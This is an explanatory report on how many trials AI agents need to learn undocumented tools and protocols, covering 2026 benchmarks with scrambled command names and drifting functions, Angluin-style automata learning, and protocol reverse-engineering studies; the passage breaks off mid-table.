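# How fast AI agents learn to operate undocumented tools and control interfaces

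## What an undocumented tool is and how learning speed is counted

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) running in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again. The agent usually has a written description of each program or device it can use. Sometimes it has none, and has to find out what the program or device does by trying things and watching the results.

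How quickly agents learn this way matters to engineers because the descriptions of real software are often wrong, out of date or missing. It also matters for AI safety because some safeguards rest on the belief that an AI system can't do much with a machine nobody has explained to it. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on how many tries the system needs, how long they take and how serious the consequences of a wrong one are.

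Most direct measurements of learning speed date from 2026, and they don't all count the same thing. "The agent learned the tool in 80 steps" means little unless the reader also knows what the agent knew beforehand, what counted as a step, and how often the agent failed altogether.

### Agents, tools and interfaces

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he settled on after collecting 211 others. A coding assistant, for example, reads a program's files, changes a line, runs the tests and, if they fail, tries a different change. Each command that reaches the files or the tests counts as an action, but the model's reasoning between commands does not.

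A tool is anything the agent operates by sending it commands, such as a web search or an office printer. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) breaks a tool into a name, a description, a list of parameters (the values a command needs, such as the city and date for a weather forecast) and the function that does the work. The agent reads the first three but sees only the function's output. A tool can therefore be undocumented to different degrees. Its description may be missing while a name like `read_file` still shows what it does, or the name may be gibberish too.

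Agents reach tools in several ways. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands through which one program operates another; a phone's weather app uses one to fetch the forecast. The entry *API* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an access point with "a well-defined syntax". An undocumented API also has a syntax, and the program receiving the commands enforces it, so an agent can learn from a rejected command. A GUI (graphical user interface) is a screen with things to look at and press, like the one on a railway ticket machine. A protocol is a set of rules for which messages two machines exchange, in what form and in what order. A card terminal and a bank follow one whenever someone pays in a shop. Even a correctly formed message fails if it is sent at the wrong moment.

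A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory of the last call, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness is the software that passes the model its observations, carries out its actions and decides what it remembers. Claude Code, a coding product from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness around the model Claude. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop of model calls and actions, and call the instructions and memory "scaffolding". The broad sense is more useful for measuring learning, because an agent whose harness discards earlier results has to learn the tool again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats what is tested as "the harness and the model working together".

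### Three situations under one word

In the mildest case, documentation exists but the agent doesn't have it. Many laboratory tests are like this because the designer has to know the right answers. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names of 28 ordinary system functions, such as listing a directory or checking a network connection, with random strings. A model that has seen a command line in training already knows what listing a directory is, so it only has to find out which string does it, which is closer to matching than to discovery.

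In other cases no description exists anywhere, but the tool resembles known ones. One example is a small firm's stock-keeping program, written by an employee who has since left. It has products, quantities and orders, and anyone who has used a similar program will guess how most of it works. The resemblance can also lead to confident mistakes. For example, deleting an order in this program might delete the customer.

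A tool that is new in kind has no manual and does not closely resemble any known tool. Such tools are hard to find and hard to create deliberately. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small interactive puzzles without instructions, excludes letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The Foundation also compared the puzzles with each other, and considered two of them probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The puzzles still rely on the ideas that objects persist and that things fall, so newness is a matter of degree.

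Results from one situation don't carry over to another. A model that identifies 28 scrambled system commands can recognise known functions by their behaviour, but this doesn't show whether it could work out a function unlike any it has seen.

It also matters whether a tool could be fully described. A currency converter can be described in two lines, and an agent that has worked them out has learned the tool. A search engine takes only a string of words, but even its makers can't write down what every query will return. Hallinan and colleagues therefore separate tools that merely lack documentation from tools too complex to document fully. One can measure how long an agent takes to learn the converter, but for the search engine one has to measure how long it takes to reach a chosen level of performance.

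### Prior knowledge and learning within a run

Suppose a box has five unlabelled buttons and a display that shows 0, and the task is to make the display show 12. One button adds 1, one adds 5, one subtracts 1, one resets the display to 0, and one only makes the box beep. With labels, four presses are enough, taking the display to 5, 10, 11 and then 12. Without labels, an agent might press each button once, ending with the reset, and then make the same four presses, for a total of nine. The five extra presses are the ones it used to learn what the buttons do.

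An agent that solves an unlabelled box in four presses has either been very lucky or encountered the box before. Learning is hard to measure in language models because they have already encountered so much in training. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) warns that this head start can be mistaken for learning during the run. Recording only whether the agent finished, or how fast, is not enough to distinguish the two.

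The head start from prior knowledge can be large, and the clearest demonstration comes from people. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game, then redrew it so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders and enemies. The rules and the shortest route stayed the same. Players of the original needed 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. With all the visual cues about objects masked, they needed 20 minutes and died 40 times, and the true averages were probably higher because many players gave up before finishing. In a smaller game, redrawing roughly doubled the number of key presses people needed, from 3,000 to 6,500. A learning program took about 4 million on either version. Redrawing didn't slow it because it had no prior knowledge to rely on.

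Language models behave more like the people in this respect. Averaged over 15 models, Toh and colleagues found that agents completed 93% of five-task episodes when the functions had their ordinary names and 32% when the names were scrambled. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every episode either way, but they took more actions when the names were scrambled. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25.1 actions per episode to 80.8. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a similar dependence on names when a language model writes code to describe how an environment works. Less informative object names made the results worse across environments.

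In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a skill while controlling for its prior knowledge and amount of practice. One way to do this is to run the same task with and without familiar cues, as Toh and Dubey did. Another is to write rules that contradict prior knowledge. In a game from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't.

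Li and colleagues also score improvement over repeated attempts separately from the level reached, and the two rankings differ. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak score (80.1, normalised across games), but Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved the most between early and late attempts, by 25.2 points against 23.0. The lead is narrow, and a model that starts high has less room to improve, so improvement alone isn't a reliable measure of learning either.

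Prior knowledge is hard to remove from a test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a leak in an earlier test of the same series. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain integers, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the correct colours for the puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test.

The replacement labels can also lower a model's score. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) tried pronounceable nonsense words, random strings and single letters as names for the objects in a puzzle about finding and building a tool. Single letters did best, with 26 of 40 episodes solved and no hallucinations or tracking errors, so they used letters throughout. With other labels, a low score might partly have reflected the model's difficulty in keeping odd names apart.

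### The units of speed

Back to the box. Suppose two agents both get the display to 12. A hasty agent presses almost at random, one press a second, and needs 60 presses. A deliberate agent reasons for about 20 seconds before each press and needs nine. People who have never seen the box need 12. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Hasty agent | Deliberate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presses (actions) | 60 | 9 |
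| Presses that only beep (failed calls) | 12 | 1 |
| Clock time | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Tokens written | 600 | 3,600 |
| Human presses divided by the agent's | 0.2 | 1.33 |

The hasty agent needs almost seven times as many actions as the deliberate one but finishes in a third of the time. If every beep locked the box for a minute, the hasty agent would take 13 minutes and the deliberate one four. Which agent learns faster by the clock therefore depends on how long each mistake delays them.

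Actions are the most common unit in tests of first contact, meaning an agent's first run in an environment new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only the moves submitted to the environment, leaving out reasoning, internal tool calls and retries inside the model. Its designers also consider data, time, compute and risk, but use actions as a stand-in for all of them, partly because actions can be counted for both people and machines. Action counts reflect time and compute least well, as the box shows. Actions also vary in size, from a single click to a script that makes a hundred calls, and testers have to decide whether such a script counts as one action or a hundred.

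Failed calls should be counted separately, even though some are useful. In *ScrambleToolBench*, a command with the wrong arguments returns an error that lists the right ones. For 19 of the 28 functions, the most efficient way to learn what they do is to make one call that reveals the arguments and a second that uses them. The other nine take no arguments and need one call each, so the whole set takes 47 calls. Failing on purpose is good practice in a simulator, but it may be a terrible idea on a machine that can break. Clock time doesn't always reflect how often people fail. Two of the redrawn games that Dubey and colleagues tested took people almost equally long, 7.7 and 7.6 minutes, but players died 20.2 times in one and 14.8 times in the other.

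Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes, and they are the usual measure of how much computation an agent uses. Using fewer tokens can take more time. Anthropic notes that a browser agent works faster when it reads a web page's underlying text than when it uses screenshots, but it also uses more tokens.

A gap between agents that looks modest in actions can be much larger in tokens. On the scrambled functions, Claude Sonnet 5 used 115.8 actions per episode against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.8, about 1.4 times as many, but it wrote 7,326 tokens per solved task against 1,584, or 4.6 times as many. The cost in money also depends on the price per token, which differs between models. If the hasty agent's model cost ten times as much per token, that agent would be the more expensive of the two despite writing a sixth as many tokens.

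A ratio to a human baseline makes results from different tasks comparable, but it depends on which humans set the baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* has ten members of the public try each puzzle for the first time. It ranks those who finish a level by how few actions they needed and uses a performer from the middle of that ranking as the baseline, such as the third best of five. It then converts the ratio into a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). People also bring prior knowledge, so a poor ratio can mean that the agent learns slowly or that the task suits what people already know.

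Each of these numbers has to be read alongside a success rate. *ScrambleToolBench* averages actions over completed episodes only, so an agent that fails most of its episodes can still look fast. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 86.0 actions but completed only two of its 20 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 115.8 and completed all 20.

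## What learning theory and protocol inference say about the number of trials needed

The box with five buttons was easy to learn because its display showed everything that mattered. Many devices don't show their full state. A printer that has gone to sleep may reject a command it accepted a minute earlier, with no visible sign of why. In 1956, Edward Moore posed the problem of learning such machines by experiment and proved that the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the size of the machine. Later results show when a learner needs far fewer trials.

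The usual model is a Mealy machine, which has a finite number of states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to a next state, which may be the same one. Avrim Blum's lecture *Learning finite state environments* describes the same idea as a box with buttons and lights. If the lights always reveal the state, the learner can map the box by trying the buttons it hasn't yet tried in each state. This doesn't work when the states are hidden, because two states can look identical and still react differently two presses later.

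### Angluin's table

Vaandrager's survey *Model Learning* (2017) includes a small example that can be pictured as a heater with three settings and no display. The "up" button always beeps, and raises the setting unless it is already high. The "down" button buzzes if pressed on high and clicks otherwise, and lowers the setting unless it is already low. Unplugging the heater resets it to low.

In 1987 Dana Angluin showed how to learn such a machine with two kinds of query. For a membership query, the learner (a person or a program) resets the machine, enters a sequence of inputs and records the output. For an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete guess to a teacher who knows the machine. The teacher either confirms the guess or supplies a counterexample, an input sequence for which the guess and the machine give different outputs.

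The learner keeps the results in a table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses after a reset, and each column stands for a short experiment run after that sequence. Each cell holds the last sound of the experiment. If two rows differ in any cell, their sequences lead to different states.

At the start the only experiments are one press of "down" and one of "up". From a fresh reset they give a click and a beep, and they give the same after any single press. The learner therefore guesses that the heater has one state. The teacher replies with a counterexample: up, up, down ends in a buzz. After adding these presses as rows, the learner notices that "no presses" and "up" have looked alike so far, but that one more "up" leads to places where "down" sounds different. They can't be the same state, so the learner adds the experiment "up, down" as a column, which separates them. Three different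 rows remain:

| Presses after a reset | Then down | Then up | Then up, down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | click | beep | click |
| Up | click | beep | buzz |
| Up, up | buzz | beep | buzz |

Six more rows, each identical to one of these three, show where the buttons lead. The learner may submit a guess only when the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if one more press from any known state leads to a row that matches a known state, and consistent if rows that look alike still look alike after any further press. The finished table has 27 cells, which take 23 different button sequences to fill.

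The number of queries grows slowly for three reasons. Every wrong guess exposes at least one state that the learner had overlooked, so a machine with *n* states needs at most *n* guesses. The learner must find the next state for each state and each of the *k* inputs, and at most *n* − 1 well-chosen experiments are enough to tell *n* states apart, which gives roughly *kn*² queries. A counterexample, the input sequence that shows a guess is wrong, may be long, but the learner can find the input that reveals the overlooked state by repeated halving, which takes about ten queries for a sequence of 1,000 inputs. The newer algorithm L# needs on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* queries, where *m* is the length of the longest counterexample, according to *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026).

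For a program with *k* = 10 commands and *n* = 20 states, *kn*² is 4,000. Trying every possible sequence of 20 commands would take 10²⁰ runs. Doubling the number of commands doubles *kn*², and doubling the number of states quadruples it.

Even so, 4,000 queries is a lot, and each query can take several actions. If each takes 20, the total is 80,000 actions, whereas the agents in *ScrambleToolBench* typically used about a hundred. Vaandrager recommends comparing methods by the total number of inputs they send, including those used to test guesses. A later algorithm, TTT, needed on average 3.9 times fewer inputs than Angluin's original across a large set of protocols, control programs and circuits.

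### Machines that cannot be reset

Some machines, such as a lift in continuous use, cannot be reset between experiments. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, gave the first algorithms that provably learn such machines. The algorithms use a homing sequence instead of a reset. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) defines this as a sequence whose outputs identify the state the machine is in afterwards, and notes that every minimal deterministic automaton (one with no redundant states) has one.

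On the heater, one press of "down" is a homing sequence. After a click the heater is on low, and after a buzz it is on medium. The learner can't tell from a click whether the heater was on low or medium before, but it only needs to know the current setting. It can begin every query with "down" and keep separate tables for queries that began with a click and those that began with a buzz.

The learner doesn't know the homing sequence in advance, so it has to infer that too. Rivest and Schapire's algorithm finds a correct description of the machine with probability 1 − δ, in time that grows polynomially with the machine's size, the length of the longest counterexample and log(1/δ). Cutting the permitted chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles log(1/δ).

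Losing the reset matters more when some steps can't be undone. Algorithms without a reset often require that every state be reachable from every other, as *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) points out, and many real systems don't meet that condition. The heater would stop meeting it if a fuse blew. *hW-inference of non Resettable State Machines* (Halm, 2021) showed that one later method doesn't always finish even under easier conditions, and repaired it for cases where a homing sequence is available.

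### The combination lock

Angluin's method also relies on the teacher, and *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes that a real black box often has none with perfect knowledge. In practice, the learner tests its guess by running more sequences on the device. If it knows the maximum number of states, a finite set of tests can show whether the guess is correct. In the worst case, that set must include every command sequence as long as the number of states missing from its guess. With 15 commands, there are 3,375 such sequences for three missing states and more than 11 million for six.

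A combination lock is the standard example of how feedback affects the number of trials needed. A four-digit lock that gives no feedback until the fourth digit takes up to 10,000 tries to open, and about 5,000 on average. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, ten tries per digit would be enough, or 40 in all. With six digits, the maximum would rise to a million tries without the clicks and 60 with them.

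The lock without clicks only has to keep track of how many digits it has received and whether they were all correct, which takes eight states, including "open". With ten possible inputs, *kn*² is 640, far below 10,000. The number is lower because the teacher provides counterexamples. If the learner guesses that the lock never opens, any counterexample has to contain the combination.

Blum concludes that a learner without a teacher can't efficiently find an exact model of such a machine through its own experiments. It can still predict the machine very well. For example, the prediction that the lock stays shut is right for 9,999 of the 10,000 combinations. Angluin proposed accepting a guess once it has passed enough randomly chosen tests. If a guess agrees with the machine on 300 random sequences, one can be about 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of such sequences. The guess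 that the lock never opens would almost certainly pass that test. Vaandrager objects to random testing because a real system's inputs come from its surroundings, which may change. The lock's owner, for example, enters the correct combination rather than random digits.

A learner doesn't need a teacher when random actions quickly reach every state of the machine. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* proves that the learner can then identify the machine exactly, in polynomial time, from its own experiments. A coffee machine with a few menus probably meets this condition. The lock doesn't, because a random entry has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it.

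Missing documentation is therefore a different obstacle from a secret key, because a failed call to an undocumented command usually gives partial feedback. In *ScrambleToolBench*, for example, one failed call reveals the required arguments. A wrong guess at a well-designed key gives no such feedback, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An agent may discover in two calls that a command needs a password and be no closer to knowing the password, which is one reason security engineers trust keys more than secrecy about how a system works. The device can also limit the number of tries. If a bank card blocks after three wrong PINs, a random guesser has a 0.03% chance of finding a four-digit PIN.

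Whether an obstacle behaves like a lock or a missing manual depends on how much the learner can find out from a failed attempt. If a maintenance mode opens only after an unusual sequence of eight commands, and all other sequences produce the same error, it behaves like a lock even if nobody intended it as one. A secret that leaks a hint after each correct character is closer to a missing manual.

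### Bank cards and network protocols

Researchers applied these methods to real devices well before language models could. Vaandrager describes how Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll learned models of bank cards from Dutch, German, Swedish and British issuers. Each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries, including those used to test each guess. The models are small, with 14 or 15 inputs and four to nine states in Radboud University's list, *Learned models of bank card protocols*. For these sizes *kn*² runs from 224 to 1,215, so the measured counts are of the order of magnitude the theory predicts.

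In the experiments, all the cards behaved differently except for identical applications on the Dutch ones. Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking. Their model of one version had four states and exposed a security flaw. The model of the newer version had three states and did not show the flaw. De Ruiter and Poll learned models of nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and found new security flaws in three of them. Those models had 6 to 16 states.

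All of these learners started with some knowledge of the protocol. The bank cards follow EMV, a published standard, so the researchers knew which commands to send. For TLS, they wrote a mapper by hand, a program that translates simple symbols such as "hello" into valid network messages and the replies back into symbols. The mapper kept the models small, and it also contained much of the knowledge that an agent with an undocumented protocol would have to discover. The query counts therefore measure how many queries it takes to learn the order in which a device accepts messages, once somebody knows how to write them.

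Old software is often closer to the undocumented case. Philips had to replace the program that starts and stops an X-ray system used during surgery with one that behaved exactly the same. Schuts and colleagues learned a model of each program, compared the models, and found faults in both programs before the new one went into the product. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of testing methods that learn as they go, describes similar work on Bluetooth devices and on Android apps, where the model's states represent screens.

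Extra equipment can reduce the time learning takes without reducing the number of queries. Several copies of a program can run different queries at once. Saving a program's state and returning to it is often faster than resetting the program and repeating the earlier commands. In one set of experiments that Vaandrager cites, saved states made learning 1.7 times as fast. An agent with a copy of the software can use both methods, but an agent that controls the only lift in a building can't.

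### Language models reading unfamiliar messages

Before a learner can send valid messages, it has to know which bytes belong together and what they mean. *SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a language model can work this out. The system takes a recorded message and the program that reads it, runs the program, records how it handles each byte, and passes the record to OpenAI's o3. The model divides the message into fields, labels them, and uses the labels it is most confident about to correct the divisions.

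Xu and colleagues give separate F1 scores for the fields themselves, their types (such as number or text) and their functions (such as giving the length of what follows). F1 is a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision, the share of proposed fields that are right, and recall, the share of real fields that the system found. If a message has five fields and the system proposes four and gets three right, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. BinPRE, the best earlier system in the study's comparison, uses hand-written rules.

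| System and messages | Fields | Types | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMPRE, eight well-known protocols | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SEMPRE, same protocols, prior knowledge forbidden | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| SEMPRE, three undocumented protocols | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| o3 alone, eight well-known protocols | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| o3 alone, three undocumented protocols | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| BinPRE, eight well-known protocols | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

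Finding the fields seems to depend little on prior exposure to the protocol, since SEMPRE's score falls only from 0.76 to 0.71 on the undocumented protocols. Identifying the types depends on it more, and that score falls from 0.72 to 0.43. However, the undocumented set contains only 26 messages, and its three protocols come from public GitHub projects, so the source code may have been in o3's training data. On one of the three, o3 alone scored slightly higher than the full system at finding the fields (0.57 against 0.50).

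The test that forbade prior knowledge is weaker evidence because it relied on a prompt instruction, and a model can't reliably ignore what it knows when told to. Some scores rose instead of falling. On DNS, the protocol that looks up internet addresses, o3 alone improved from 0.70 to 0.87 on fields when given the instruction, so the prompt evidently changed more than the model's use of prior knowledge.

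Xu and colleagues also replaced o3 with DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus and described the results as comparable, but the average field score fell from 0.76 to 0.58, which is still above BinPRE. The choice of model therefore matters, and since o3 dates from 2025, newer models would probably do better.

These scores measure how accurately a system reads messages, not how many trials it needs, since SEMPRE learns from recorded traffic and a copy of the program. Other studies also give the system more information than an unknown device would. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists one on proprietary industrial protocols, in which the models received raw data and existing knowledge about protocols, and one on malware, in which the model received program code. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Based LLM Evaluation For Protocol State Machine Inference* (2025)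 covers the order of messages instead of their format, but it uses RTSP, a protocol for controlling media streams. RTSP's public specification describes three states, which a model could reproduce from memory.

### Noise, change, damage and prior knowledge

Angluin's bound assumes that the same inputs after a reset always give the same outputs. Real systems lose messages, respond late or behave randomly. When researchers learned models of TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data, they had to remove retransmissions and everything that depended on timing. Repeating a query helps if the errors are independent. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. This triples the number of queries, and it only works if the learner can return to the same state before each repetition.

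The machine must also stay the same while the learner studies it. If an update changes what one button does, some cells of the table become wrong, and the algorithm doesn't make the learner recheck them. The bound doesn't cover how fast an agent notices such a change.

All queries count equally in the theory, whether they turn on a light or erase a disk, so a learner that minimises the number of queries has no reason to leave dangerous inputs until last. An engineer with a real machine might accept 500 harmless trials to avoid one that breaks it. The bounds also assume a finite list of inputs. A command that accepts any text has an unlimited number of possible inputs, and somebody has to group them into a few useful kinds before the bounds apply.

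Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the learner rules that let it infer the answers to some queries without running them. For example, if the learner knows that a certain sequence of inputs always returns the machine to its starting state, it doesn't have to repeat its earlier experiments after that sequence. A language model learns many such rules in training, but they may be wrong.

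An agent also rarely needs to learn the complete machine. Angluin's algorithm finds every state and transition, but printing one page requires only a few of a printer's functions. The bound is therefore not a minimum for an agent with a particular task. An agent can finish in 80 actions where the formula gives thousands of queries without contradicting the theory, because it may have guessed well from experience or the task may have required only a small part of the tool.

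## Undocumented APIs and command-line tools: controlled experiments

An experimenter who builds a tool knows what every command does, so they can count how many of an agent's actions were necessary. Several groups did this in 2026 with simulated computers, everyday software and puzzles. The best models learned a fixed set of unknown commands well enough to finish a first task in about 40 to 50 actions. They did much worse when a command changed after they had learned it.

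### Twenty-eight commands without names

Each *ScrambleToolBench* episode has five tasks on a simulated computer, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID. The agent reads the goals in plain English. Toh and colleagues replaced the 28 command names with strings like `fn_3d8a`, hid the lists of arguments, and disguised the arguments' names, the labels on the returned data and the words that signal success or failure. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode keep their ordinary names.

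Each task requires four of the 28 functions and a submission, so an agent that already knew the system could finish in five actions, and the limit is 100. Tasks share some functions and the agent keeps its record of earlier tasks, so it can reuse what it has learned.

With scrambled names, the completion rate averaged 32% but varied widely among the 15 models. Three completed every episode, six completed none, and the other six completed between 5% and 60%.

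Scrambling roughly tripled the number of actions that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed, but most of the extra actions came early in the episode. It used 41.6 actions on the first task, 16.5 on the second and 5.7 on the fifth, where the minimum was five. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 50.4 on the first task to 7.0 on the fifth. This is fast learning, but the error messages help a great deal by listing the right arguments. By the end of the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had made working calls to only about 21 of the 28 functions, and Claude Sonnet 5 to about 22.

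Some models failed because they stopped trying. GPT-5.4 quit in all its failed episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of actions in 97.5% of its failures. How long a model persists depends partly on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much it reasons before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 11 of 20 scrambled episodes at low effort and quit the other nine, but it completed all 20 at high effort. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore reflect how soon it quits as much as how well it can learn.

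### Commands that change

Toh and colleagues then made the system less stable in three ways. With mapping drift, seven of the 28 names switch functions between tasks. With random failures, 15% of valid commands return a timeout message, although these timeouts don't count towards the limit of 100 actions. With time windows, some commands start a countdown. If the agent doesn't finish within ten actions, the system resets and the values collected so far become useless.

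The table gives the percentage of episodes that each model completed. Each complication applies on top of the scrambled names.

| Model | Ordinary names | Scrambled names | Drift | Random failures | Time windows | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
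| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

The fall to 3% overstates the decline in performance, because one failed task makes the whole episode count as a failure. With all three complications, Gemini 3.5 Flash still solved 4.05 of the five tasks on average, or 81%. A model with an independent 81% chance on each task would complete 35% of its episodes (0.81⁵). Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but solved 2.85 tasks on average.

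Random failures did little harm to the strongest models. After a timeout, it usually makes sense to resend the same command. Claude Sonnet 5 did so immediately in 72% of cases, while the small open model GPT-OSS 20B never did. Time windows did the most damage of the three when applied alone, probably because ten actions leave little room for trial and error. In one episode, Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped exploring as soon as the countdown began and finished in three steps using commands it already knew.

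Drift is more revealing than the completion rates suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with drift, but it paid for this in actions:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, stable names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, drift | Claude Sonnet 5, stable names | Claude Sonnet 5, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
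| 5 | 5.7 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 43.2 |

Both models get steadily cheaper to run when names are stable. When names drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets only slightly cheaper after the second task, and Claude Sonnet 5 costs almost as much to run on the fifth task as on the first.

Some of the extra actions were calls to commands that no longer worked the way the agent had learned. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. In one episode, Qwen had found a command that searched files. After a drift, the command returned empty results, and Qwen kept trying new search patterns in case the file had a different kind of name. It didn't consider that the command itself had changed.

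### What a change should cost

Toh and colleagues calculated the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. It would first identify all 28 functions in 47 calls and then submit its first answer, for a total of 48 actions. After a drift, it could use its notes to find any function that had moved.

For example, suppose command A reads files, B lists folders and C tests connections. After a drift, B reads files, C lists folders and A tests connections. An agent that needs to read a file calls A and gets a connection test. It checks its notes for the command that used to test connections and calls C, which lists folders. It then checks for the command that used to list folders and calls B, which reads the file. This method takes three calls, two more than if nothing had changed.

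In the benchmark, the seven moved functions form a single loop, so the search takes at most six extra calls. A random search would take about 14 on average. Each time the agent gets an unexpected function, it only has to try that function's old location. It doesn't need to know how many functions moved or that they form a loop.

Of the 20,475 ways to choose four functions out of 28, 5,985 include no moved function. The chance that a task needs at least one moved function is 1 − 5,985/20,475, or about 71%. Multiplying this chance by six gives an expected 4.25 extra calls per task.

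The agents used far more actions. On tasks two to five, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 23.7 actions beyond the necessary five, or 5.57 times the ideal number. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 31.9 extra actions, or 7.52 times the ideal, and its ratio rose to 8.94 at low reasoning effort.

These ratios overstate the effect of the drift itself, because the ideal agent has identified everything in the first task, while the real agents were still discovering functions later on. That discovery would have taken extra actions even without drift. With stable names, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 9.8 actions per task on tasks two to five and Claude Sonnet 5 used 16.4. Subtracting these figures leaves about 19 and 21 actions caused by the drift, or 4.4 and 4.8 times the ideal.

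The gap is even smaller over a whole episode. The ideal agent would need about 85 actions (48 for the first task and 9.25 for each of the others), while Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 155 and Claude Sonnet 5 about 194. The figure of 85 is slightly too low, because an agent has no reason to notice the drift during a task that needs none of the moved functions, and its outdated notes can then lengthen a later search.

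The agents' choices are stronger evidence than these totals that they weren't using their notes well. Whenever an agent found that a name had changed, Toh and colleagues checked whether one of its next three actions was the call that its notes pointed to. Gemini 3.1 Pro made that call in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% if it had picked at random from the names it knew. Claude Sonnet 5 made it in 14.1% of cases, compared with 10.6% for random picks, a difference that is unlikely to be chance but is too small to help much. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its calls to names it had already explored fell from 164 to 132 per episode, but it made the call its notes pointed to no more often.

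### Memory and self-written manuals

The agents may have failed to use their notes because the notes were scattered through a long record of past actions. To test this, Toh and colleagues gave four models a persistent memory with two tables. One lists what each command seems to do, which arguments it takes and how confident the model is, and the other holds recipes for tasks. The model can edit both tables in every reply, and the harness shows it the current version before every action.

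Memory raised the average completion rate by 8 percentage points with scrambled names alone, by 14 with drift and by 9 with all three complications. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest single gain, from four completed episodes out of 20 to ten with all three complications. Many of the other gains were one or two episodes and could easily be luck.

Memory mainly reduced wasted calls. With drift, it cut the number of times Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated an identical call from 38.2 to 24.6 per episode. But the model still followed the trail in only 12.8% of cases, compared with 10.9% for random choice. The table often contained the answer, but the model would have had to read it in reverse, from a function to its old name. A table can also preserve mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with memory (2.76 times per task) than without it (2.38).

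Hallinan and colleagues studied a more deliberate kind of note-taking, in which a model writes a manual for the tools and tests it on real tasks. Their benchmark, *OpaqueToolsBench*, has three environments. The first contains 150 short problems, such as fetching the weather or computing an area, each with two to four functions whose names and descriptions are hidden to varying degrees. In the second, the agent plays chess by choosing which of several unlabelled chess programs makes the next move. In one version the programs differ in strength, and in the other each suits a particular phase of the game. In the third, the agent answers hard research questions using unlabelled search engines, each covering one part of a fixed collection of documents.

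In the method, ToolObserver, an agent attempts a task with the current manual, which may be empty at first. An editor model then reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again. For the short problems, the editor receives only what the tools returned. For chess and search, it processes training tasks in batches and also receives the correct answers or some other measure of success. It then merges the results from the batches, keeping the rules that several batches support.

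The results below are for GPT-5 as the agent. The chess figure is the percentage of moves on which the agent chose the best program.

| Environment | Before | With ToolObserver's manual | With a correct manual |
|---|---|---|---|
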